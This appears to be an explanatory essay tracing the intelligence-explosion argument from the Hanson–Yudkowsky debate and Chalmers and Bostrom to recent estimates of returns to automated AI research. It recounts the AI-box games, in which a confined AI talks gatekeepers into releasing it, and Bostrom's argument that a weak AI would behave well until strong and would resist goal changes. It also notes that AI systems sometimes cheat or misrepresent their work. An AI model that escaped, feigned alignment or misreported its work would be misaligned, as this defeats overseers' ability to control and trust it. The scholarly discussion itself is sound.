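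Yudkowsky also tested Vinge's claim that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up. In 2002 he played a confined AI in two text conversations, each with a volunteer gatekeeper who could choose to let it out. Both did, as did a third in 2005. By his own account, he lost two later games. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the volunteers. The games still show that a person who intends to refuse may give in to a human, a much weaker opponent than the machine Vinge had in mind.

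### Could one project race ahead alone?

The economist Robin Hanson started a blog called *Overcoming Bias* in 2006, and Yudkowsky also wrote for it. In November and December 2008 they debated there whether an AI could "foom", their word for improving itself extremely quickly. Thousands of people followed the debate, as one of them recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

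Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that it would have an almost unprecedented impact, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed about the chance that a single AI would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". Hanson put it below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%.

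Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help make better tools. It keeps all its improvements to itself until it is so far ahead that it can take over most of the world's industries. Few investors would believe such a plan, and Hanson asked why anyone should believe a similar story about an AI. His real example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to improve the work of the people who improve computers. Six years later, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. He had the right idea, a skilled team and a long head start, but his tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a useful tool depends on thousands of small insights as well as a few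 big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, the engineers' own brains, which better tools could not improve. An AI that could rewrite its own design would not have that limit, he argued, so past growth rates would be a poor guide to what came next.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compared the two situations to an investor who spends the interest on a bond and one who reinvests it. The first investor's gains grow in a straight line, y = m · t, where y is the amount gained, t is time and m is a constant. The second investor's gains grow exponentially, dy/dt = m · y. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to run out of improvements quickly or to "go FOOM", because gradual growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

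That does not follow from the equation, as a reader pointed out under the post. If m is 2% a year, y doubles every thirty-five years, and if it is 2% an hour, y doubles in a day and a half. The equation does not make the middle speeds unlikely. Yudkowsky's better argument was that people can react only to changes within a narrow range of speeds. A processor of the time could perform about 10¹⁵ operations one after another in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. Many possible speeds lie outside that range, so he thought an AI's progress would probably seem to people either stalled or nearly instantaneous. But another reader replied that an AI would begin at a human pace, since people would do all the early work and would still make its parts for some time after that.

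Yudkowsky gave other reasons, independent of the self-improvement loop, to expect a jump. A slowly improving AI might take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or legally rent more. He suggested that even if ten thousand times as much computing power made it only ten times better at improving itself, that would still be a large speedup. He pointed out that the brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas a program might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

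#### Whether improvements would spread

Hanson thought that even a fast explosion was much more likely to be shared, with thousands of firms and their AIs improving together. He counted three earlier events that had caused a sudden, lasting rise in the growth rate of the world's capacities: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each time, the gains were shared more widely, because information leaked more easily and latecomers could copy the leaders. Chimpanzees had been unable to copy humans, for example, while most countries could eventually build factories.

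In reply, Yudkowsky argued that AIs would find it hard to exchange improvements. Even if two AIs ran the same program, they would store what they learned from seeing their first apple in different forms, and the problem would be much worse if their designs differed. Every project he knew of in 2008 used its own design, and programmers hardly ever bought ready-made knowledge for a new system. An AI would therefore find it much easier to improve itself than to sell the improvement to a rival. He added that sharing among AIs would not save people, because nobody can install an upgrade in a human brain.

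Much of this depended on what intelligence is made of. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, the general design of a mind, so a few deep insights might produce a very large gain. Hanson thought it was mostly content, a huge store of particular knowledge and skills that no small team could collect quickly. AI's development since then fits Hanson's view better on this point. The leading systems learn from enormous quantities of text using enormous amounts of computing power, and rival companies use closely related designs. But Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be predicting many specialised AIs that would match people only as a group. Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could do advanced biology without being able to learn many other jobs, and today's general-purpose models fit that view better.

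#### What counts as evidence

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to reason about an event that has never happened. Hanson wanted to use ideas that economists had already tested on real cases of growth. He argued that anyone can invent a new concept that makes a distant future look inevitable, so people should first show that the concept works on something they can check. Yudkowsky asked how this rule would have helped someone predict the effects of human intelligence before humans existed. Hanson conceded that such an observer might not have had enough evidence to predict them well.

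Hanson also thought that Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how much an AI would have to grow to take over the world. He thought its total capacity would have to increase by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, and he understood Yudkowsky to mean that this would take roughly a week. Yudkowsky answered that it would take some years to push the AI to the critical point, and that his argument would still hold if the fast part took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping such a project secret for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

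Yudkowsky's main evidence that intelligence could exceed the human level was how badly people think. He wrote that they cling to silly ideas and chase false leads, and he estimated that correcting such faults alone would speed up the intellectual part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. His objection seems to deserve more weight than it received, because the argument's third premise is about how hard the next improvement is to find, and a list of faults gives little evidence about that.

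Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Before the debate, 45 people supported the motion and 40 opposed it; afterwards, 32 supported it and 33 opposed it. The main effect was to make about twenty people undecided, which Hanson told them they should be.

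### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

David Chalmers came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. His 2010 paper grew out of a talk he gave at the Singularity Institute's 2009 conference. He wanted to set out the argument so clearly that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong.

He used three labels. *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human, *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and *AI++* is superintelligence. The argument runs:

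1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to build them. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion is much weaker than Yudkowsky's and is consistent with superintelligence arriving in 2300. He thought there was a better than even chance of human-level AI before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

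Chalmers gave two main arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the second argument. Intelligent life might be so hard to evolve that it appears on hardly any planets, but anyone who asks how hard it is will be living on one of them. We may therefore learn little about the difficulty of the task from evolution's success on Earth. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers took this objection seriously enough to rely mainly on the brain simulation argument.

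The second premise holds if people can improve the method that produced the first AI. Chalmers expected programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to meet this condition. Ordinary human reproduction would not, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children.

The third premise is Good's loop, and it relies on the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, Chalmers's argument only requires the thesis to hold up to that level.

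The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller improvements may approach a limit and never pass it. Chalmers replied that his definitions already excluded this, because each generation must exceed the last by at least a fixed amount. The reply is correct as a matter of logic, but it leaves doubt about whether such generations will exist. Chalmers's evidence that they will is fairly thin. He pointed out that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person is small compared with the difference in what they design, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. But Turing was one of many people working on computers, and the example concerns a single invention, not a long series of improvements.

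Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles into three groups:

- **Structural obstacles** would break the loop itself. Humans might be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to build anything better than themselves, or the returns might diminish. He considered diminishing returns the most serious of these, but noted that a small gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects.
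- **Correlation obstacles** would make the explosion less interesting. Machines might become better and better at programming without improving much at science or politics.
- **Manifestation obstacles** are the defeaters. People might choose not to build AI+, or the first AI+ might choose not to build a successor.

He considered the third kind the most serious. He thought it entirely possible that someone would use laws, money or military force to prevent an explosion, though he was not sure this could work indefinitely. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to stop such research, because that would make a foreign power more likely to succeed first.

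The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper. By Chalmers's count, about four endorsed the claim that a singularity was likely, eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it. Six of the eight AI researchers among the commentators endorsed the claim or were sympathetic to it. The commentators were not a random sample, so these figures cannot be generalised to AI researchers as a whole. Only three of the seven who rejected the claim discussed Chalmers's premises in any detail. The other four mostly argued that intelligence needs something machines would lack, such as understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that engineers could try to build those in too.

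### Digital minds and returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked with the Singularity Institute, gave more concrete reasons to expect a short step from AI to AI+. They listed advantages that a mind would have simply because it was software. It could run on a computer that fills a warehouse, whereas a brain has to fit inside a skull. Signals travel through a computer at close to the speed of light, but along nerves at about a hundred metres a second at most. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain can take very few sequential steps in the time a processor takes billions.

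Copying may matter even more. Raising and training an engineer takes over twenty years, but anyone with enough hardware can copy a program in minutes, including everything it has learned. Copies can also share the same goals, which would spare them many of the disputes that slow down human organisations. And a digital mind can edit itself, or test a change on a copy first, while people can hardly access the workings of their own brains.

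These are good reasons to think that the first human-level AI would not remain a single human-level worker for long, but they give less support to the third premise. A million copies of an engineer could still run out of good ideas, and copies of the same mind might all miss the same thing. Yudkowsky himself had pointed out in 2008 that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human.

Yudkowsky turned to this problem in 2013 in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In 2008 he had doubted that mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff. He now asked a narrower question that he thought might be answerable, which was how much an AI improves when it uses intellectual work to get better at intellectual work. If each unit of improvement leads to more than one further unit, the process sustains itself. He compared this to a chain reaction in a pile of uranium.

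He set out three positions. In the first, most problems require exponentially more effort for each equal step of progress, so *w* units of work return only log(*w*). With logarithms to base ten, a million units of work yield a gain of six. Adding those six to the original million raises the gain only to about 6.000003, so further rounds of self-improvement add almost nothing. In the second position, which he attributed roughly to Hanson, returns stay slightly above the break-even point, as they have in the world economy for many decades. AI then speeds up growth gradually, and no single system matters much. The third position was his own. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He took this as a sign that better minds do not become exponentially harder to make, at least up to the human level.

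Yudkowsky called that summary of human evolution "incredibly oversimplified". It also describes how hard it was for natural selection to improve a brain, and an engineer may find it much easier or much harder to improve a program. The summary doesn't cover anything above the human level, where the explosion is supposed to happen.

Yudkowsky also used the nuclear example to warn about speed. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late. If the neutrons that emerged immediately had produced the same average on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Enrico Fermi, who was in charge, understood this and could shut the reactor down in time. Yudkowsky thought that nobody understood minds nearly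 as well as Fermi understood the reaction.

Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns, so that others could check it against history, computer chess, chip manufacturing and other evidence. He did not claim to have settled which side was right. His proposal was closer to what Hanson had been asking for, although Yudkowsky still wanted to study the underlying causes instead of comparing the explosion with the Industrial Revolution. Solomonoff had written down such a curve in 1985, but it assumed that machine researchers would become cheaper and more numerous, not more intelligent.

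### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford who had taken part in the Extropians' discussions in the 1990s, brought most of this work together in *Superintelligence* (2014). He expressed the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

**rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

*Optimisation power* is the amount of skilled design effort put into improving the system, by people or by the system itself. *Recalcitrance* is how much effort each further improvement takes. Progress can therefore speed up because more effort goes in or because improvements become easier. Bostrom paid special attention to the "crossover", the point after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do. Until then, a project can grow only about as fast as it can add staff and money. Afterwards, each improvement also adds to the effort going into the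 next one.

How fast an AI improves depends heavily on recalcitrance. Suppose, for example, that an AI has just passed the crossover and people's contribution is small enough to ignore. Its ability starts at 1, and its optimisation power always equals its ability. At the start, one unit of optimisation power raises its ability at a rate of one point a year. Its ability then develops as follows.

| Time since the start | Recalcitrance rises in step with ability | Recalcitrance stays the same | Recalcitrance falls as ability rises |
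|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 months | 1.75 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 11 months | 1.9 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 1 year | 2 | 2.7 | No finite value |

In the first case, the AI's ability grows, but the difficulty of improving it grows just as fast, so it gains one point a year forever. In the second, its ability grows exponentially, doubling about every eight months. In the third, where recalcitrance is one divided by ability, the equation breaks down after a year, as Solomonoff's did at his infinity point. All three AIs use all their ability to improve themselves, and an observer might have trouble telling the first two apart for the first six months.

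Bostrom argued that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, could well be low around the human level. Programmers might be missing one last insight, and when they found it, fast computers might already be available to run the program. A system that had just learned to read properly could absorb whole libraries. He also thought people overestimate the gap in intelligence between a dull person and Einstein. It may be tiny compared with the whole range of possible minds, and an AI might cross it almost before anyone noticed.

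These arguments are plausible, but the formula does not supply the numbers they need. It has no unit for intelligence, so nobody can say what a gain of one point would be, and changing the scale can make explosive growth linear. It also provides no independent way to measure recalcitrance. Researchers can calculate it only afterwards, by dividing the effort spent by the progress made, and only for levels that AI has already reached. Without an independent estimate, the formula is compatible with any speed of takeoff. Economists later replaced some of these quantities with measurable ones, such as the computing power an AI program needs for a given task.

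Most of *Superintelligence* is about what would follow an intelligence explosion. If takeoff lasts a week, a project with a six-month lead will finish before its nearest rival has started, and Bostrom thought it might then be able to take control of the world. If takeoff lasts ten years, a six-month lead matters much less. The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky over whether takeoff would involve one project or many is therefore partly about how fast it would be.

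Bostrom then explained why such power would be dangerous. He argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence need not care about people. Almost any goal would also give it reasons to protect itself, acquire resources and stop anyone from changing that goal, since each of these would help it achieve the goal. And a weak AI with bad goals would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough not to need to, so good behavior in tests would be poor evidence that it was safe. Yudkowsky and others had already made versions of these points, but they were scattered across many blog posts and papers.

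### Where the texts appeared

| Year | Text | Place of publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2001 | Yudkowsky's early writing | His own and the institute's websites, and mailing lists |
| 2008 | The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky | A blog, and from 2013 a free ebook |
| 2010 | Chalmers | A philosophy journal, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* |
| 2012 | Muehlhauser and Salamon | *Singularity Hypotheses*, an academic collection from Springer |
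| 2013 | Yudkowsky | A technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| 2014 | Bostrom | A book for general readers from Oxford University Press |

The mailing lists included the Extropians' list and SL4, which opened in February 2000 for people who were already comfortable with ideas such as superintelligence. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the discussion took place mostly outside universities, and he suspected that its speculative flavour had put academics off. The later texts came from more respectable publishers, but none of those in the table appeared in an AI journal or at an AI conference. AI students had one chance to come across the subject in their ordinary reading, in the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Published in December 2009, it mentioned Friendly AI for the first time and cited Yudkowsky.

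## How did the argument become a claim that can be measured?

Yudkowsky's seed AI was a single program that would understand its own design and rewrite it. The AI systems that made the most progress after 2012 were neural networks. A neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can edit them the way a programmer edits code. Improvements came from teams of researchers who tried ideas on large clusters of chips and kept the few that worked. From about 2015, writers on the intelligence explosion therefore paid less attention to one machine rewriting itself and more to many AI systems doing the work of an AI company's researchers.

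This version of the argument is easier to check. Companies know how many researchers and chips they have, and outsiders can estimate how much computing power a model needs to reach a given score on a test. Nobody had found a comparable way to measure Bostrom's "recalcitrance".

### From one machine to a workforce

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will build one that is only fairly good at it. The weaker system would still be useful, so competing companies would use it immediately. By the time a machine like Good's appeared, AI would already be speeding up research and the rest of the economy.

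Christiano defined a "slow" takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This is still very fast, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether the world would get a period of warning, and much less about how far the world would eventually change.

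Yudkowsky's main evidence for a sudden jump was human evolution, in which brains not very different from a chimpanzee's proved capable of science. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting our ancestors for the ability to develop technology, so it could appear suddenly as a by-product. Engineers, by contrast, select for usefulness at every step. His answer works only if half-capable systems are useful. So far they have been, but the change has still been quick. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems' share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

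Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used growth models to study the same question. His 2021 report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, started from a feedback loop in the distant past, when more people had more ideas and better ideas made it possible to feed more people. In a 1993 study that Ord describes, the economist Michael Kremer found that growth rates had risen over the last million years roughly in proportion to population. The loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. Davidson argued that AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more AI workers.

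In his second report, published in 2023, Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years. As a reader noted in the online discussion of *The AI explosion might never happen*, AI in this model contributes to AI research somewhat earlier than to the wider economy.

These models covered chips and the whole economy. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson asked whether better software alone could make progress faster and faster if AI systems did all the research at an AI company and the company got no more chips. They concluded that it could, because past returns to AI research looked high enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

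The automated workforce would be far larger than those of today's frontier companies, which employ thousands. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the 500,000 figure is wrong by a factor of ten. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than current ones.

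### How r decides the outcome

A workforce of that size would speed up research at first, but ideas get harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, measure the balance between these two effects. *Software efficiency* is the amount of AI work a company gets from each chip, and r is the number of times this efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency doubles three times while cumulative effort doubles twice, r is 1.5.

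In the simplest model, AI systems do all the research, the number of chips stays the same, and researchers lose nothing by working in parallel. The rest follows in three steps:

1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research effort as the one before.
2. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.
3. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before, which is the same as 2^(1/r − 1).

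If r is exactly 1, the next doubling needs twice the effort and has twice the workforce, so it takes just as long. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 1.5, the second needs 1.59 times as much effort from twice as many researchers, so it takes 0.79 times as long, or 4.8 months, and the third takes 3.8 months. If r is 0.8, the second needs 2.38 times as much effort, so it takes 1.19 times as long, or 7.1 months, and the third takes 8.5 months.

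| Efficiency, compared with the start | Months taken if r = 0.8 | Months taken if r = 1 | Months taken if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 times | 22 | 18 | 15 |
| 64 times | 58 | 36 | 22 |
| 512 times | 119 | 54 | 25 |
| 4,096 times | 222 | 72 | 27 |

The differences are small at first. After a year, efficiency has risen 3.6-fold with an r of 0.8 and 4.9-fold with an r of 1.5. A company that had just automated its research might need good records to tell whether it was in an explosion or a fizzle.

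In the last column, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 29 months. That limit comes from two assumptions in the model. One is that r never changes, but as Chan and colleagues note, r must eventually fall below 1 because there are physical limits to how much work a chip can do.

The other assumption is that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, each round of improvement takes some minimum time, which, as Ord pointed out, rules out infinite growth by a definite date. In the example with an r of 1.5, the fifth doubling takes only 2.4 months, while a frontier training run can take three months or more. The model would be unreliable from about then on, a year before the date when it predicts infinite growth, but efficiency would have risen sixteenfold by then.

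Ord's more basic criticism of such models is that they describe a *labour explosion*, in which the AI systems doing the research become more numerous but not necessarily more intelligent. Solomonoff's 1985 model had the same limitation. Ord suggests treating the result as a lower bound, since AI systems could also put some of their effort into becoming more intelligent.

### What the estimates of r are worth

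The most widely used estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. It measures research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and results by existing estimates of how quickly better software reduced the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. For language models, it puts this improvement at about threefold a year.

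Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large: the 90% interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and only just. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) made a new estimate and collected those of other researchers, which also fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. These include one from a study of computer chess by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and the one Davidson and Houlden used in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

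| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Chess has the best data, because chess programs have ratings that researchers can follow from year to year, and it also has the lowest estimate. In the other fields, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress and had to assume that it was constant. They also note that counting papers in one field misses ideas from elsewhere. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, a technique that came largely from work on computer vision.

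Computing power is a more serious problem. AI companies were buying far more chips during the years these estimates cover, and some software improvements only work well at a large scale. Chan and colleagues therefore warn that gains counted as software progress may have depended on having more chips. If so, r would be lower at a company whose supply of chips had stopped growing. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made to a model after its main training, and including them would raise r. The estimates also measure *training* efficiency, but the size of an automated workforce depends on the cost of *running* a model, and nobody knows whether research reduces training and running costs at the same rate.

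Despite these doubts, Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to show how fast an explosion could be. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and find that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if r stayed the same and nothing else slowed it down. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

That calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6. Ho and Whitfill themselves call such values unrealistic, and most economists expect less than a doubling because researchers duplicate each other's work. If doubling the number of researchers only doubles the pace, and the average r stays the same, the tenfold speedup takes nearly two years. That is still very fast, so the conclusion depends much more on whether r is above 1 than on this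 assumption.

Davidson and Houlden allowed for more of the uncertainty by running a model many times with different values. They thought it about 60% likely that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) described the evidence on r as inconclusive but recommended that researchers prepare for the possibility that r is high enough.

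### Chips, training time and stubborn tasks

The simplest model leaves out experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a fixed number of chips limits how many tests they can run. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of what OpenAI spends on research, and researchers for the rest. If each contributes to progress in proportion to its cost, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips increases research output by only 26%. An explosion would then require an r above 3, and every central estimate is lower than that.

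More efficient software also reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. If a company can then run twice as many experiments on the same chips, it has twice as much of everything that research needs, and the threshold returns to 1. But if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the savings go into making each experiment larger, and the threshold does not return to 1.

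Ho and Whitfill report that an earlier study by Whitfill and Wu gave opposite answers depending on how large experiments were assumed to need to be. Researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips if small experiments are enough, but hardly at all if experiments must be close to the size of frontier models. Ho and Whitfill propose settling the matter by randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much they discover.

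A shortage of chips might also limit the explosion without preventing it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a standard economic formula in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about thirty times faster. That limit rules out runaway growth, but a company that reached it would make a year's progress in about twelve days, which would easily meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion.

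Training time similarly limits progress by setting a minimum length for each round, but a few rounds can still produce large gains. If a company trained a new model every three months and each was four times as efficient as the last, efficiency would rise 256-fold in a year. Companies can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, or use efficiency gains to shorten training. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has direct evidence of how much these methods could achieve.

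The tasks that AI cannot do are harder to model. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, dropped the assumption that AI does all the research and separated two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much of that work it does per chip. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion happens only if both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same AI workforce is spread over more and more tasks.

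Tadepalli estimated capability using tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combined this trend with the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks and calculated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The estimated returns were 3.45 on capability and 1.07 on efficiency, and both have to exceed 1.

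When Tadepalli varied the inputs to reflect their uncertainty, an explosion occurred in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, and the model may produce explosions too often because it leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. The finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations is more reliable. How fast efficiency improves was also by far the largest source of uncertainty. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth on that measure and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

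The task-length estimate treats length as the only thing that makes a task difficult, but some short tasks, such as deciding which of two ideas to pursue, may be among the last that AI learns to do well.

### Chollet, Thorstad and Naam

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued against the older idea of a single self-improving machine in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that a brain achieves little alone, and that most human problem-solving ability lies in books, tools and institutions. He saw no reason to think that a slightly more intelligent machine could design a greater intelligence, since no individual person could. He added that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet it advances at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists grows exponentially.

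Yudkowsky replied that a chimpanzee surrounded by the same books and institutions does not become a scientist, so brains must matter a great deal. An AI would also not have to rebuild civilisation, because it could read what people have already written. These are good replies, but Chollet's comparison with science needs a different reply. Scientific discoveries do not produce new scientists in proportion to their value, whereas more efficient AI software immediately lets a company run more AI researchers. The comparison shows that ideas get harder to find, but not whether an AI workforce would grow fast enough to compensate. Chollet's objection therefore becomes a claim that r is below 1.

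Thorstad makes the same claim with better evidence. In his semiconductor example, research effort had to grow eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, or just over four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or about 21 times, which gives an r of about 5. Productivity can therefore fall sharply in a field where returns are still far above the threshold. The comparison makes the loop look somewhat stronger than it would be, because the research effort in those figures includes equipment as well as people, and an automated workforce with a fixed number of chips would increase only the labour.

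Thorstad's other main point is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and similar measures. This is harder to answer, because estimates of r measure how much less computing power a given level of ability needs, not how much better the best system gets. If further progress depends on a few exceptional insights, millions of ordinary AI researchers might not be enough. Tadepalli similarly objects that the standard economic model implausibly implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

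The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam has made two objections. In a 2014 post on the writer Charles Stross's blog, he argued that designing a mind probably becomes disproportionately harder as the mind becomes more intelligent, so each generation of machines would improve less than the last. This is again a claim about r, and the existing estimates neither confirm it nor rule it out.

His more recent objection is about timing. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) was sceptical of recursive self-improvement when many people in AI expected a fast takeoff. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the post on his blog, describes it in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) as an argument that an explosion is not imminent.

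Chan and colleagues partly agree. They think the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months, mainly because AI is progressing rapidly in fields where a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of AI research.

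Another objection came from one of Patel's readers, who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what the essay described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel conceded that current models are less productive because they have limited ability to learn on the job, and that it is naive to think GPT-6 could automate all office work. But an explosion requires AI to do AI research, not every office job. Chan and colleagues expect companies to automate AI research early, because it is done on computers and its results are often easy to measure.

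### What AI companies have measured

Anthropic has published figures on how much of its own research and development AI has automated. Its staff divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the time employees spend on it, and rated its level of automation. Between March and August 2026, the share of work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

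The increase is remarkable, but it does not measure how much faster Anthropic's research has become. If AI did that 26% instantly and people did everything else at their old pace, the research as a whole would go about 35% faster. AI also helps people with the remaining tasks, which would raise the figure, but supervising AI takes time, which would lower it. Anthropic has not released the list of tasks or their individual ratings, so Tadepalli could not use them to estimate how quickly AI's share of research is growing.

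OpenAI has reported similar evidence. In September 2026, the company said that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of Chan and colleagues' paper. But GPT-6 still failed some of the company's research debugging tests that experienced researchers could pass in hours or days.

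Google has been less specific. In a statement that Chan and colleagues quote, it said its staff use AI in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas, but "to different degrees depending on the task".

Even heavy use of AI would not prove that progress is accelerating. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory must keep increasing its research effort just to keep progress steady, and AI may now be supplying much of that increase.

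Individual research projects provide another kind of evidence. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts had. They also cite an automated system that chose a research idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, though workshops have lower standards than the main conference. AI systems still sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and Chan and colleagues warn that systems with high benchmark scores may not speed up real projects.

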